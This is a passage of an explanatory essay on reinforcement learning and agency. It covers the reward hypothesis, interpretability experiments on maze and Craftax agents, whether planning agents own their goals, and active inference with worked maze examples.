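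Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start instead from preferences between possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a reward function can express these preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from the standard theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
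- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Adding the same first step *t* to two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. Given all five, the utility *u* of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* is

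u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This has the same form as Bellman's equation. It also means an earlier step can't reverse a preference about what comes later. Suppose someone wants variety and prefers carrots for dinner after cheese for lunch, but cheese for dinner after carrots for lunch. No reward that depends only on the current meal can express this, because it would have to make carrots both better and worse than cheese. A designer can usually avoid this problem by including the last meal in what the agent observes.

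Other objections are harder to answer. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that completeness rules out values that people can't compare, perhaps including happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them, but a reward function has to give each a number, so it can't represent the difference. They also object that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so no assignment of utilities to the two sums produces both choices.

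A defender can reply that such preferences are irrational and that a well-designed agent shouldn't have them. This reply is reasonable for the gambles but less convincing for happiness and justice, where being unable to rank two options may be the right response. Abel and his co-authors recommend that researchers remain open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't reject rewards.

Even if the hypothesis were true, it would mean only that a reward can describe any goal, not that an agent trained on the reward has that goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from what it observes, from objective goals, where the preferences belong to a designer who watches from outside.

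### Goals that shape what the agent notices

Reinforcement learning normally separates the description of the world from its evaluation, so a designer could change the reward without changing the states. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that both come from the agent's goal. They take the idea from the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued in about the seventh century that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose. For example, a thirsty person may count very different objects as cups.

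In an example from Amir and colleagues, a person plans a walk to the park. If the person only wants to get there, every route belongs to one group. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call such groups *telic states*, from the Greek word for an end. Formally, a goal is a preference between probability distributions over experiences, and a telic state contains all the distributions that are equally good for that goal.

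The same would happen in the two-room maze. A rat that wants only to be full can treat the rooms as one if cheese and carrots are equally filling, but a rat that wants cheese has to tell them apart. Models like MuZero's can merge situations in the same way. If Amir and colleagues are right, giving an agent a new goal may not be enough, because the agent may have learned to ignore the differences that goal depends on. Their proposal is more a mathematical framework than a tested theory, and it doesn't address how an agent gets its model of the environment.

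### Finding and changing a goal in a network

If a trained network contains a goal, it should be possible to find it and replace it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an attempt to do this with a network that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The researchers found 11 channels, sets of numbers laid out like the maze, that seemed to track where the cheese was. They edited these channels to make the cheese appear to be on a square they chose, and measured the probability that the network would take the path there. In 13 by 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably also tracks it in other ways.

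The experiment shows that researchers can redirect the network by editing its internals, but it's less clear that they changed its goal. If you convince someone looking for their keys that the keys are in the kitchen, they will go there, but they still want the keys. Similarly, the edits may have changed where the network located the cheese without changing its tendency to approach cheese. To change the goal, an edit would have to send the network to some other object while its record of the cheese's position stayed correct.

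In a preliminary experiment with a larger network, researchers looked for goals in an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained probes to predict which item the agent would gather or make next. The probes did no better than probes that saw only the game screen, and the researchers could not use them to steer the agent. They had more success training copies of the agent on new rewards, such as for killing cows or making torches, and then transplanting the weights that had changed most into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy. When they transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

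This agent does not seem to store its current goal in any single place. The researchers interpret the transplanted weights as something like a set of reflexes, each tied to one kind of target. They found no sign of long-range reasoning that they could direct at a target of their choice.

Language models may be different, since a user can state the goal in words. Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids to a marked square. Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. About 83 per cent of its moves made sense on that map, and 58 per cent of its mistakes on the real grid would have been correct moves on the map. Many of its errors therefore seem to come from false beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But the model also moved towards things that were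 irrelevant to the task. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. These results are correlations, because the researchers didn't test whether editing the map changed the model's moves.

### The argument for ownership

Planning gives a simple argument that an agent's goals can be its own:

1. An end is an agent's own if the agent represents it and chooses actions by how it expects them to affect it.
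2. A planner represents its end and chooses actions in this way.
3. So a planner's end is its own.

The first premise is plausible because an end that meets it explains what the agent does without reference to anyone else's wishes. If the planning rat stopped wanting carrots, it would stop turning right, and if it learned that the carrots had been moved, it would go to where they were now.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, supports the second, arguing that reinforcement-learning systems which search forward in a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The view is appealing because when a search predicts unwanted cheese on the left, that prediction counts against turning left in the agent's own computation, much as a reason would in a person's deliberation. *Agency from a causal perspective* likewise treats doing things for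 reasons as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the results of different actions as the essential property of agency. By that standard a Q-learner isn't an agent, a conclusion Butlin would reject.

The argument covers fewer planners than it seems to. A planner whose model records only that room 1 "brings 4" does not represent cheese, so cheese can't be its end. The argument may also cover a goal-conditioned Q-learner, which doesn't plan. The learner's input *g* represents the end, and Q(s, a, g) estimates how well each action serves that end, so the learner meets a literal reading of the first premise without predicting any outcome.

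A defender could accept that result or tighten the premise to require that the agent predict the *outcomes* of its actions. The tighter version seems better. If someone tells an agent that predicts outcomes that a corridor is now blocked, it can work out that its route no longer leads to the goal. The goal-conditioned Q-learner will walk into the barrier, because its choices follow what used to serve the goal. Under the tighter premise, the robots that plan towards a picture of the goal are the clearest artificial case, but also the one critics find least convincing.

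### The designer chose the reward

The obvious objection is that a planner's goals belong to whoever wrote its reward function. The usual reply is that evolution played the same role for people. As *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* puts it, if human learning works by reward, evolution shaped our reward signals over millions of years, yet nobody concludes that a person's wish for dinner belongs to natural selection.

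The parallel isn't perfect, because a designer has intentions and evolution has none. A company may build an agent to sell insurance. But someone made for a purpose can still have ends. Parents sometimes have a child hoping for an heir to the farm, and a child who grows up to love farming loves it as much as anyone does. Ownership depends on whether the end now guides the agent, so the reply succeeds against an objection that relies on origins alone.

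In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada uses the same parallel to argue that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible for what it does. He reasons that a designer or biology has to fix the reward function before learning starts, and that the agent can't learn its way out of it because the reward function defines what counts as successful learning. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes might choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. Likewise, an agent with a bad reward function can do good only by accident or through ignorance. If people are reinforcement learners, which Sripada treats as an open empirical question, they aren't truly responsible for what they do either.

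He considers several ways out:

- A larger and more complicated world gives the agent more choices, but the same reward function ranks them.
- Randomness makes the agent less predictable without giving it any control over its aims.
- A second reward function could select the first, but something has to fix the second one in advance.
- A reward for "whatever morality requires" would let the agent revise its principles by reasoning, but another agent could just as well start with a reward for whatever its selfish interests require.

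He also accepts that people acquire particular goals. A child may come to love the Detroit Lions, an American football team, through afternoons with their father and friends. He thinks biology fixes only what makes such attachments possible.

Sripada's argument is about responsibility and doesn't deny ownership. If anything it assumes ownership, since he describes the reward function as setting what the agent seeks for its own sake. But for him the agent's ends are found in the reward function, whereas in the ownership argument they are found in what the agent represents when it chooses. Suppose an agent learned to pursue cheese because cheese and reward always went together in training, but its designers wanted it to find the exit. By Sripada's standard, an agent that goes for the cheese and ignores the exit is making a mistake. By the ownership standard, it is competently pursuing its own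 end, and the designers made the mistake. The second description seems better after deployment, when the reward function has stopped running and nothing will ever correct the agent.

### Anyone can replace the goal

An operator can change a robot's goal picture so that it stacks blocks in the morning and scatters them in the afternoon, and the robot will do both equally well. One might conclude that neither goal was the robot's own.

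Human goals can also be changed from outside, so being replaceable doesn't by itself stop a goal from being the agent's own. A rat's desire for sucrose can disappear after one illness and one more taste. A drug that suppresses appetite removes a person's wish for lunch, but the wish was still the person's own before the drug took effect. So a defender can say that an agent owns a goal at a particular time, and that the robot owns the goal of stacking blocks until someone changes the picture.

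But a person's goals are connected to one another. If someone secretly replaced a nurse's wish to help patients with a wish to harm them, the new wish would conflict with her other wishes, her habits and her opinion of herself, and she might notice and seek help. The robot has nothing that could conflict with a new picture. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The robot might do quite well on goal-directedness and badly on autonomy.

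The robot's designers built it to bring about whatever the picture shows, and this deeper goal stays the same when the picture changes. But the robot represents only the blocks in the picture, not the general aim of matching pictures, so under the first premise of the ownership argument the robot has only the passing goals. This awkward result suggests that representing and using an end is enough for it to guide an agent, but that people usually want more than guidance when they call an end someone's *own*.

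### The agent cannot endorse or revise its ends

Many philosophers think that whether a goal is the agent's own also depends on the agent's attitude to its desires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons care about which of their desires move them to act. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. If the addict takes the drug anyway, the desire is in one sense their own and in another sense a force acting against them. A standard planner has no attitude, for or against, towards its goal.

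The simplest reply is that a dog doesn't reflect on its desires either. A dog that waits by its bowl wants its dinner, and it would be strange to say that the desire isn't its own because it has never reflected on it. Requiring endorsement also risks a regress. If a desire becomes mine when I endorse it, something must make the endorsement mine, and Sripada's second reward function has the same problem. These replies show that an agent can have ends without endorsing them, but endorsement may still be needed for governing oneself, which is probably what Frankfurt's readers care about.

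Michael Bratman's account of planning raises a related objection. For Bratman, an intention settles what to do, and the agent then works out how to do it. Someone who has decided to visit Rome stops weighing Rome against Paris and starts looking at trains. A planner that starts over at every step never settles what to do in this way.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning to argue against this account. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. This makes planning a form of deliberation, so an intention that comes before planning can't end deliberation. The agent also doesn't choose an end first and the means later, because it computes the value of each option by simulating the steps that lead to its outcome, so the value of going to Rome already depends on the trains. According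 to the abstract, this applies at different levels of detail, from choosing to get a drink to choosing the angles of the arm that picks it up.

The abstract is persuasive about how people choose ends and means together, since people do give up on a trip to Rome when they see the fares. It is less persuasive as a replacement for intention. A settled intention also keeps someone on course when a slightly better option turns up, and lets other people rely on them. Simulation explains how an agent finds a good plan, but an agent that only simulates has no reason to stick to yesterday's plan if today's estimate is slightly different. The robots that plan again after each action are examples, because their goal persists only as long as the picture does.

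### Nothing is at stake for it

A rat that fails to find food will starve, but a Go program that loses is no worse off. Some critics would say a goal is the agent's own only if achieving it matters to the agent.

This requirement is too strong if it means that the agent must benefit. People make wills to help grandchildren they will never meet, and they gain nothing when the money arrives. Perhaps nothing is good or bad *for* a Go program, but that would only show that it has no welfare, and an agent could have ends without welfare.

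A better version of the objection is about what makes a goal real and not just a way of talking. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing something. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that temperature as its goal, and a rock to have the goal of rolling downhill. We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these descriptions are right. A reward function that gives 0 for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. One way to pick out the real goals would be to look at what is at stake for the system, because a living thing has to keep itself alive.

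Under the ownership argument, another test is whether anything in the system represents an outcome and compares ways of reaching it. The rock has no goal because nothing in it represents the bottom of the hill or compares ways of getting there. Researchers can look inside a planner for these features, but the experiments on trained networks show how hard that can be, and researchers still have to decide what counts as representing a goal.

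### Where the agent stops

Abel and colleagues think that such decisions can't be avoided. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to them. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, which they call a reference frame. Their example for the boundary is a model-free learner built on a neural network. An observer could count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat everything before them as part of the environment.

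Whether a goal is the agent's own depends heavily on where the agent's boundary lies. If the agent is only the robot arm and its planner, the goal picture comes from outside, but if it also includes the operator, the larger system supplied its own goal. The objection that a machine's goals come from its designers depends on the boundary too. Textbooks place the reward function in the environment, so a machine's reward looks like someone else's demand, while a rat's reward is computed in its own brain. But an engineer could copy the reward code onto the robot's computer without changing its behavior, and it would be odd if that made the robot's goals its own.

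This is a good reason to distrust arguments that rest on whether the reward is "internal". Ownership can depend on a frame of reference without being up to the observer, just as the speed of a train has a right answer once the frame is fixed. Some frames are more useful than others. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's view that it is most useful to understand certain systems as agents, which suggests choosing the frame that best predicts and explains what a system does. They admit they have no formal definition of a frame yet, and their case is a philosophical argument without a proof.

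If a robot works alone for a week after receiving a picture of its goal, we can explain nearly everything it does while drawing the agent's boundary to exclude the operator. If the operator changes the picture every few seconds, we can explain very little that way, and the goals more naturally belong to the operator. How long an agent keeps a goal, and how much it does toward that goal without help, therefore bears on whose goal it is.

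### Agents that choose their own goals

Researchers call agents that set their own goals *autotelic*. The earliest versions gave an agent extra reward for novelty or surprise. Later ones let it propose goals and rewarded it for learning progress, so that it would choose goals it was getting better at. If such an agent's success at opening a box had risen from 20 to 50 per cent, while its success at pushing a ball had stayed at 95 per cent, it would practise opening the box.

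Other systems ask a language model which goals are worth trying. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely language models' choices of goals match people's. In the game, a player chooses one of six potions to make, then picks ingredients and learns whether the recipe is right. Some recipes are longer than others, and some help with others. After practice, players had 144 free rounds, then an unannounced test. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

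People explored gradually, and different people chose different goals. Most of the models either kept making one potion they had already worked out or performed surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student in the experiment, helped only a little. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison, so newer systems might do better. (GPT-5.4, playing through the same online interface as the people, didn't change the conclusions.)

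The study measures whether models choose goals as people do, not whether the goals are the models' own. Someone who makes the same potion 144 times has still chosen to make it. The researchers told the models to choose goals, but they gave the human participants the same instruction, and those participants got no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

An agent that chooses its own goals avoids the objection that anyone can set them. Sripada's objection still applies, because the rule for choosing, such as favouring learning progress, is as fixed as any other reward. Choosing also adds less to ownership than one might expect. The agent with the box represents an open box and may plan how to open it, but learning progress is only a number that raises or lowers its preference for practising with the box. The agent chooses the goal because a number is higher, much as the Q-learner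 chooses to turn left.

An agent could do better by planning its goals as well as its actions, as people sometimes do. Someone who doesn't yet enjoy the piano may take it up because they expect to love it in a few years and would like to be a person who does. To do this, an agent would need a model that predicts how its own wants would change, and a present want to judge the result by. That present want would also have come from somewhere, but the agent's other goals would explain why it had the new one. The picture in the robot's goal slot has no such explanation.

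## Goals as preferred predictions in active inference

A robot that plans towards a goal picture acts to make its camera image match the picture. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many colleagues, describes all goals in roughly this way. The agent has *prior preferences*, a probability distribution over what it might observe, and it acts to make its observations fit that distribution. For a rat that wants cheese, the distribution gives eating cheese a high probability. Because this distribution looks like a forecast, some people have concluded that the agent needs no rewards, and perhaps no desires.

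### Assuming success and working backward

A planner can choose its actions by assuming that it has reached its goal and inferring what it must have done to get there, much as a detective reasons from a result to the actions that would explain it. Matthew Botvinick and Marc Toussaint, in *Planning as Inference* (2012), discussed the possibility that brains plan this way.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, works out the mathematics for agents with rewards. He adds an imaginary fact about each step, that the step was "optimal", and gives it this probability:

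P(optimal | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) )

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards have to be 0 or less. In the two-room maze, where cheese on the left is worth 4 and carrots on the right are worth 3, subtracting 4 from both gives 0 and −1. The probability of being optimal is then 1 for a trip to the cheese and 0.37 for a trip to the carrots. If both turns were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rat turned left, given that the trip was optimal, is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. A rat that acts on this inference turns left on 73 per cent of trips. With rewards ten times as large, it would almost always turn left.

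This method can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a third door has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a prize worth 10 and otherwise leads to nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. Assuming success makes this door look about 40 times as likely as the cheese, because the method infers that a rat that did extremely well was lucky. Levine fixes this by holding the world's probabilities constant and inferring only the actions, so that the agent can't assume good luck. An agent that doesn't yet know its environment faces a further inference problem. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) recommends a modified method, K-learning, for this case.

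The designer may not need to write a reward. In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) specify only the outcome they want and infer a policy that would reach it. The reward follows from the mathematics. In the simplest case, it is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's last action brings about the outcome. Their agents learned several simulated robot tasks faster than agents trained by other methods. They learned values without searching ahead in a model, so "planning as inference" doesn't always involve planning at the moment of choice.

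### Expected free energy

Active inference also starts from a desired result, but it uses two distributions. Q(o | a) is what the agent predicts it will observe if it follows the plan *a*, and P̃(o) is its prior preferences. The agent gives each plan a score, the expected free energy G, and favours plans with low scores:

G(a) = KL[ Q(o | a) ‖ P̃(o) ] + ambiguity

The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions are from the preferences and is 0 when they match. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the true state of the world. A dirty window increases ambiguity because the same room can look different through it from one moment to the next.

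Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, also gives the more common form of the same quantity:

G(a) = − E[ ln P̃(o) ] − expected information gain

E is an average over the predicted observations, and information gain is how much those observations would change the agent's beliefs about what it can't see directly. The two forms agree because varied observations tend to lower the risk, while the ambiguity term subtracts any variety that is only noise, leaving the variety that is informative. In the second form, a plan can be good because it leads to preferred observations or because it teaches the agent something.

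### The maze with preferences for rewards

The rat's rewards can be converted into preferences by making each food's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Cheese gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³) = 0.73 and carrots get 0.27, a ratio of about 2.7. If the rat knows where the food is, turning left has an expected free energy of −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and turning right has −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Turning left is better by exactly 1, the difference between the rewards, so the ranking is the same as for a reward maximizer.

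Reward maximization and active inference can disagree when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a new door leads to cheese 73 per cent of the time and carrots 27 per cent of the time. A reward maximizer still prefers the certain cheese, since its reward of 4 is more than the new door's average of 3.73. But the outcomes predicted for the new door match the rat's preferences perfectly, so its expected free energy is 0, and the active-inference rat chooses it. Tripling both rewards before converting them into preferences makes the rat choose the certain cheese again, because 95 per cent of its preference is then for cheese.

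The food is now hidden, with the cheese equally likely to be in either room and the carrots in the other. Before turning, the rat can look through a window or stay where it is. A reward maximizer that takes its own future beliefs into account will look, because it can then find the cheese every time and get a reward of 4 instead of an average of 3.5. Wei points out that the best reward-maximizing policy already explores when exploring increases its expected reward.

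The standard form of active inference also favors looking, but for a different reason. It scores fixed sequences of actions using the rat's current beliefs, so the scores don't reflect that looking would change which way the rat turns. Under those beliefs, "look, then go left" and "stay, then go left" are equally likely to end in cheese. Looking scores higher only because it adds an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Once the rat has looked, it plans again and goes to the cheese.

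This bonus can be too large or too small because it stays at 0.69 however much reward is at stake. If looking reduced the rat's reward by 0.6, the rat would still look, though the information is worth only 0.5 to it. If the foods were worth 40 and 30 and looking reduced the rat's reward by 1, the rat would not look, though the information would be worth 5.

### When active inference maximizes reward

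*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves when the two approaches coincide. It multiplies all rewards by a number β before converting them to preferences, then lets β grow without limit, so that in the limit only the best outcomes have any probability. It also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers its current state exactly. Under these conditions, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when planning one step ahead.

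Longer plans are a problem because a fixed sequence of actions can't include "look, then go wherever the cheese is". A newer scheme, *sophisticated inference*, works backward from the last decision and assumes at each point that the agent will choose well given what it has found. Da Costa and colleagues show that it maximizes reward over any finite number of steps, under the same assumptions. If several plans are equally rewarding, it favours those that keep more options open.

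Wei asks how much the information bonus helps the standard scheme. He derives an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, and this limit is smaller with the bonus. That doesn't prove the agent loses less. The result also assumes that preferences are strong enough to outweigh curiosity and that every step offers an information gain of at least 2. It doesn't apply to the maze, where the one hidden fact has two possibilities and can provide a gain of at most 0.69.

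Sophisticated inference has the opposite weakness. It adds the bonus even though it already anticipates how information will improve later choices. Wei notes that such an agent may be distracted from its task unless its preferences are strong.

### Habits and the worthless cheese

In many versions of active inference, a habit is a prior probability for a plan, which rises each time the agent follows that plan. Leaving out a term for how well each plan fits what the agent has already observed, the rule is:

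probability of plan ∝ habit(plan) × exp( −G(plan) )

Since the habit grows through repetition alone, it resembles the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues proposed. Suppose the rat knows where the food is, and the cheese then loses its value. The preference for cheese relative to carrots falls from 2.7 to 1 to about 1 to 20. With no habit, the rat turns left, towards the cheese, only 5 per cent of the time. With a habit that would by itself make turning left nine times as likely as turning right, it does so 31 per cent of the time, and with one that would make it 99 times as likely, 83 per cent.

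So the well-practised rat fails the devaluation test for a different reason than the Q-learner. It predicts that it will find cheese, which it doesn't want, but turns left anyway because the habit outweighs the prediction. Levine observes that an uneven prior over actions can always be written as part of the reward instead. A 99 to 1 habit of turning left has the same effect as an extra reward of about 4.6 for turning left, so in the formula the habit is equivalent to a liking for turning left, though both differ from a liking for cheese.

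In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) use "prior" differently. Their agent has an internal variable, called its intention, and the prior is a fixed distribution over that variable that ignores the goal. The agent acts habitually when it draws its intention from the prior, and in a goal-directed way when it infers which intention would lead to the desired observation. The same network turns both kinds of intention into movements, so skills learned as habits remain available for new goals.

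Devaluation can also take two forms. The rat's preference for cheese itself might fall, as in the calculation above. Or the rat might only ever have preferred a full and settled stomach. Illness would then teach it that cheese leads to nausea, so it would seem to lose its desire for cheese even though only its predictions had changed. Eating its fill would work similarly, since more cheese would now make it uncomfortable.

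### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Most demonstrations of active inference use small problems. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) had agents learn to cross a three-by-three grid between opposite corners. Each agent compared up to 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reached the goal. The agents differed only in their preferences. Some had nearly all their preference on one square, while others had it spread over several. Some also had a separate preference for each time step, which marked out a route.

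Agents with a marked route and concentrated preferences all reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onward, largely because the researchers had told them where to be at each step. Among agents without a marked route, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and after that at least 60 per cent succeeded in most episodes. But these agents eventually discovered all six routes and learned more about their surroundings, so they might cope better if something blocked their path.

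*AXIOM* (2025) describes a more ambitious agent. The agent learns to play simple video games from the screen by dividing the picture into objects and modelling how they move and collide. It then simulates different sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. The researchers, some of whom work at the AI company VERSES, compared it with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a model-free agent that learns from little experience. Each agent played 10,000 steps of each of ten games that the researchers had designed. The table gives average total rewards for five of the games.

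| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. The researchers write that it did at least as well as the others in every game, but by their own figures it came last in Drive and Cross. It has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. These results are impressive for so little practice, though the games suit an agent with built-in assumptions about objects.

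AXIOM's results are weaker evidence for expected free energy. Removing the information gain raised its average score in eight of the ten games, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that curiosity can draw the agent to informative places where it loses points. Without the information gain, AXIOM chooses plans by the reward it predicts, so its success probably comes more from its model than from a new kind of goal.

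In principle, active inference doesn't require a model of the world. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) observes that most practical active inference agents still depend on one, and proposes a model-free approach. Comparing agents remains difficult. *JAXbounce* (2026) argues that research on active inference with continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds, lacks a common benchmark, and offers a game similar to Pong as one.

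### The dark-room problem

Friston's theory rests on the free-energy principle, roughly the claim that living things act to avoid surprising observations. Critics object that a creature with this aim should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing would surprise it. Animals stay in such places only to sleep or hide.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that whether an observation is surprising depends on the creature. An animal whose nature leads it to expect food and activity would find a dark room very surprising. If we add a dark closet worth 0 to the rat's maze, the rat's preferences become 0.72 for cheese, 0.27 for carrots and 0.01 for darkness. The rat can predict exactly what it will see in the closet, but the closet's expected free energy is 4.3, compared with 0.33 for the cheese.

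This defence works mathematically, but it does so because the modeller gave the rat a low preference for darkness. A rat with its preference concentrated on darkness would go straight to the closet and stay there. The principle of avoiding surprise therefore explains why animals leave dark rooms only when it is combined with an account of what they prefer. Information gain provides another reason to leave, but only while the rat has something to learn.

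In *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein treats the problem as serious for theories that try to explain motivation by prediction alone. He argues that the solutions proposed within predictive coding, the related theory that the brain works by reducing prediction errors, either conflict with the evidence or require too much computation. He allows that the free-energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealized model.

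### Do predictions replace desires?

The case for replacement is easiest to see in movement. On one account, a person who reaches for a cup first predicts the sensations of an arm that is already reaching, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true. The brain needs no separate command, only a prediction that it briefly protects from correction by evidence that the arm is still. If choices work the same way, perhaps people have no separate desire for a cup or a dinner, but predict having it and act to bring that about. The subtitle of a 2012 paper by Friston and colleagues, *Optimal Control without Cost Functions*, fits this ambition.

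Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press objected in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that trying to explain everything by the mismatch between expectation and reality leaves out important parts of thought and behaviour. Clark defended the predictive approach in *Beyond Desire?* (2020), arguing that predictions of the right kind can serve the functions people ordinarily attribute to desires.

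Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer are more conciliatory in *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022). They separate models of movement, which need not contain desires, from models of decisions, which do. The decision models contain mathematical terms that specify what the agent desires and how strongly, though these terms are not labelled "desire". They illustrate this with a simulated agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, such as wanting a reward or information.

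This seems right for models of decisions. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. A false belief should change to fit the world, whereas an unmet desire calls for a change in the world. Active inference treats its distributions of predictions and preferences this way. If a hungry rat learns that the maze is empty, its predicted probability of cheese should fall, but its preference for cheese should not. With only one distribution, learning that there was no cheese would remove the rat's reason to look for some elsewhere. Torresan and colleagues describe comparing the two distributions as comparing how things are with how they should be for the agent.

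Preferences and expectations can both be probabilities and still be different things, just as a shop's prices and debts are different even though both are recorded in the same currency. Defenders of replacing reward with preferred predictions can argue that the brain needs only one kind of quantity, which would be an interesting discovery about brains.

Prior preferences also differ slightly from rewards. Probabilities must add up to 1, so they record only how much the agent prefers one thing to another. Rewards of 104 and 103 give the same preferences as 4 and 3, and a rat that loves both foods would have the same distribution as one that barely tolerates them. Prior preferences can also rank a gamble above both of its possible results, which ordinary rewards can't do. The rat did this when it chose the mixture of cheese and carrots over certain cheese. This ranking violates independence,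 one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues need to express preferences as a reward. It might suit a creature that wants variety, but it is a mistake for one that simply likes cheese better.

### Whose preference is it?

A prior preference seems more like an agent's own goal than a reward does, because it is part of the agent's model of itself and its world. An active-inference planner that prefers cheese and predicts which turn leads to it also meets the ownership argument's condition, because it represents its goal and acts on that prediction.

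An ordinary planner does the same if its model records that the food in room 1 is cheese and how much cheese is now worth. Converting that worth into a probability doesn't make the goal any more the rat's own, just as copying reward code onto a robot's computer doesn't make the goal any more the robot's own. It also doesn't change where the goal comes from. Torresan and colleagues explain that someone generally has to specify the preferences in advance, because most active inference agents can't learn what they should do. AXIOM's goal comes from the points that each game awards.

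Da Costa and colleagues mention that an agent can also update its preferences through learning. Whether this would help depends on how the agent learns. If agents learned to prefer whatever they observed most often, a rat raised in a cage would come to prefer the cage. That preference would come from the rat's experience and not from a designer, but the rat would have had no reason of its own to adopt it.

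The strongest argument for a difference between preferred predictions and rewards is that an animal dies if it strays too far from a certain body temperature, so its preference for that temperature helps keep it alive. This would answer critics who think that a goal is an agent's own only if something is at stake for it. But the stake comes from the animal's dependence on warmth, which would be the same if its brain represented warmth as a reward. The preferred distribution alone doesn't provide a stake, since a program with the same distribution over temperatures could run indefinitely in a cold room.
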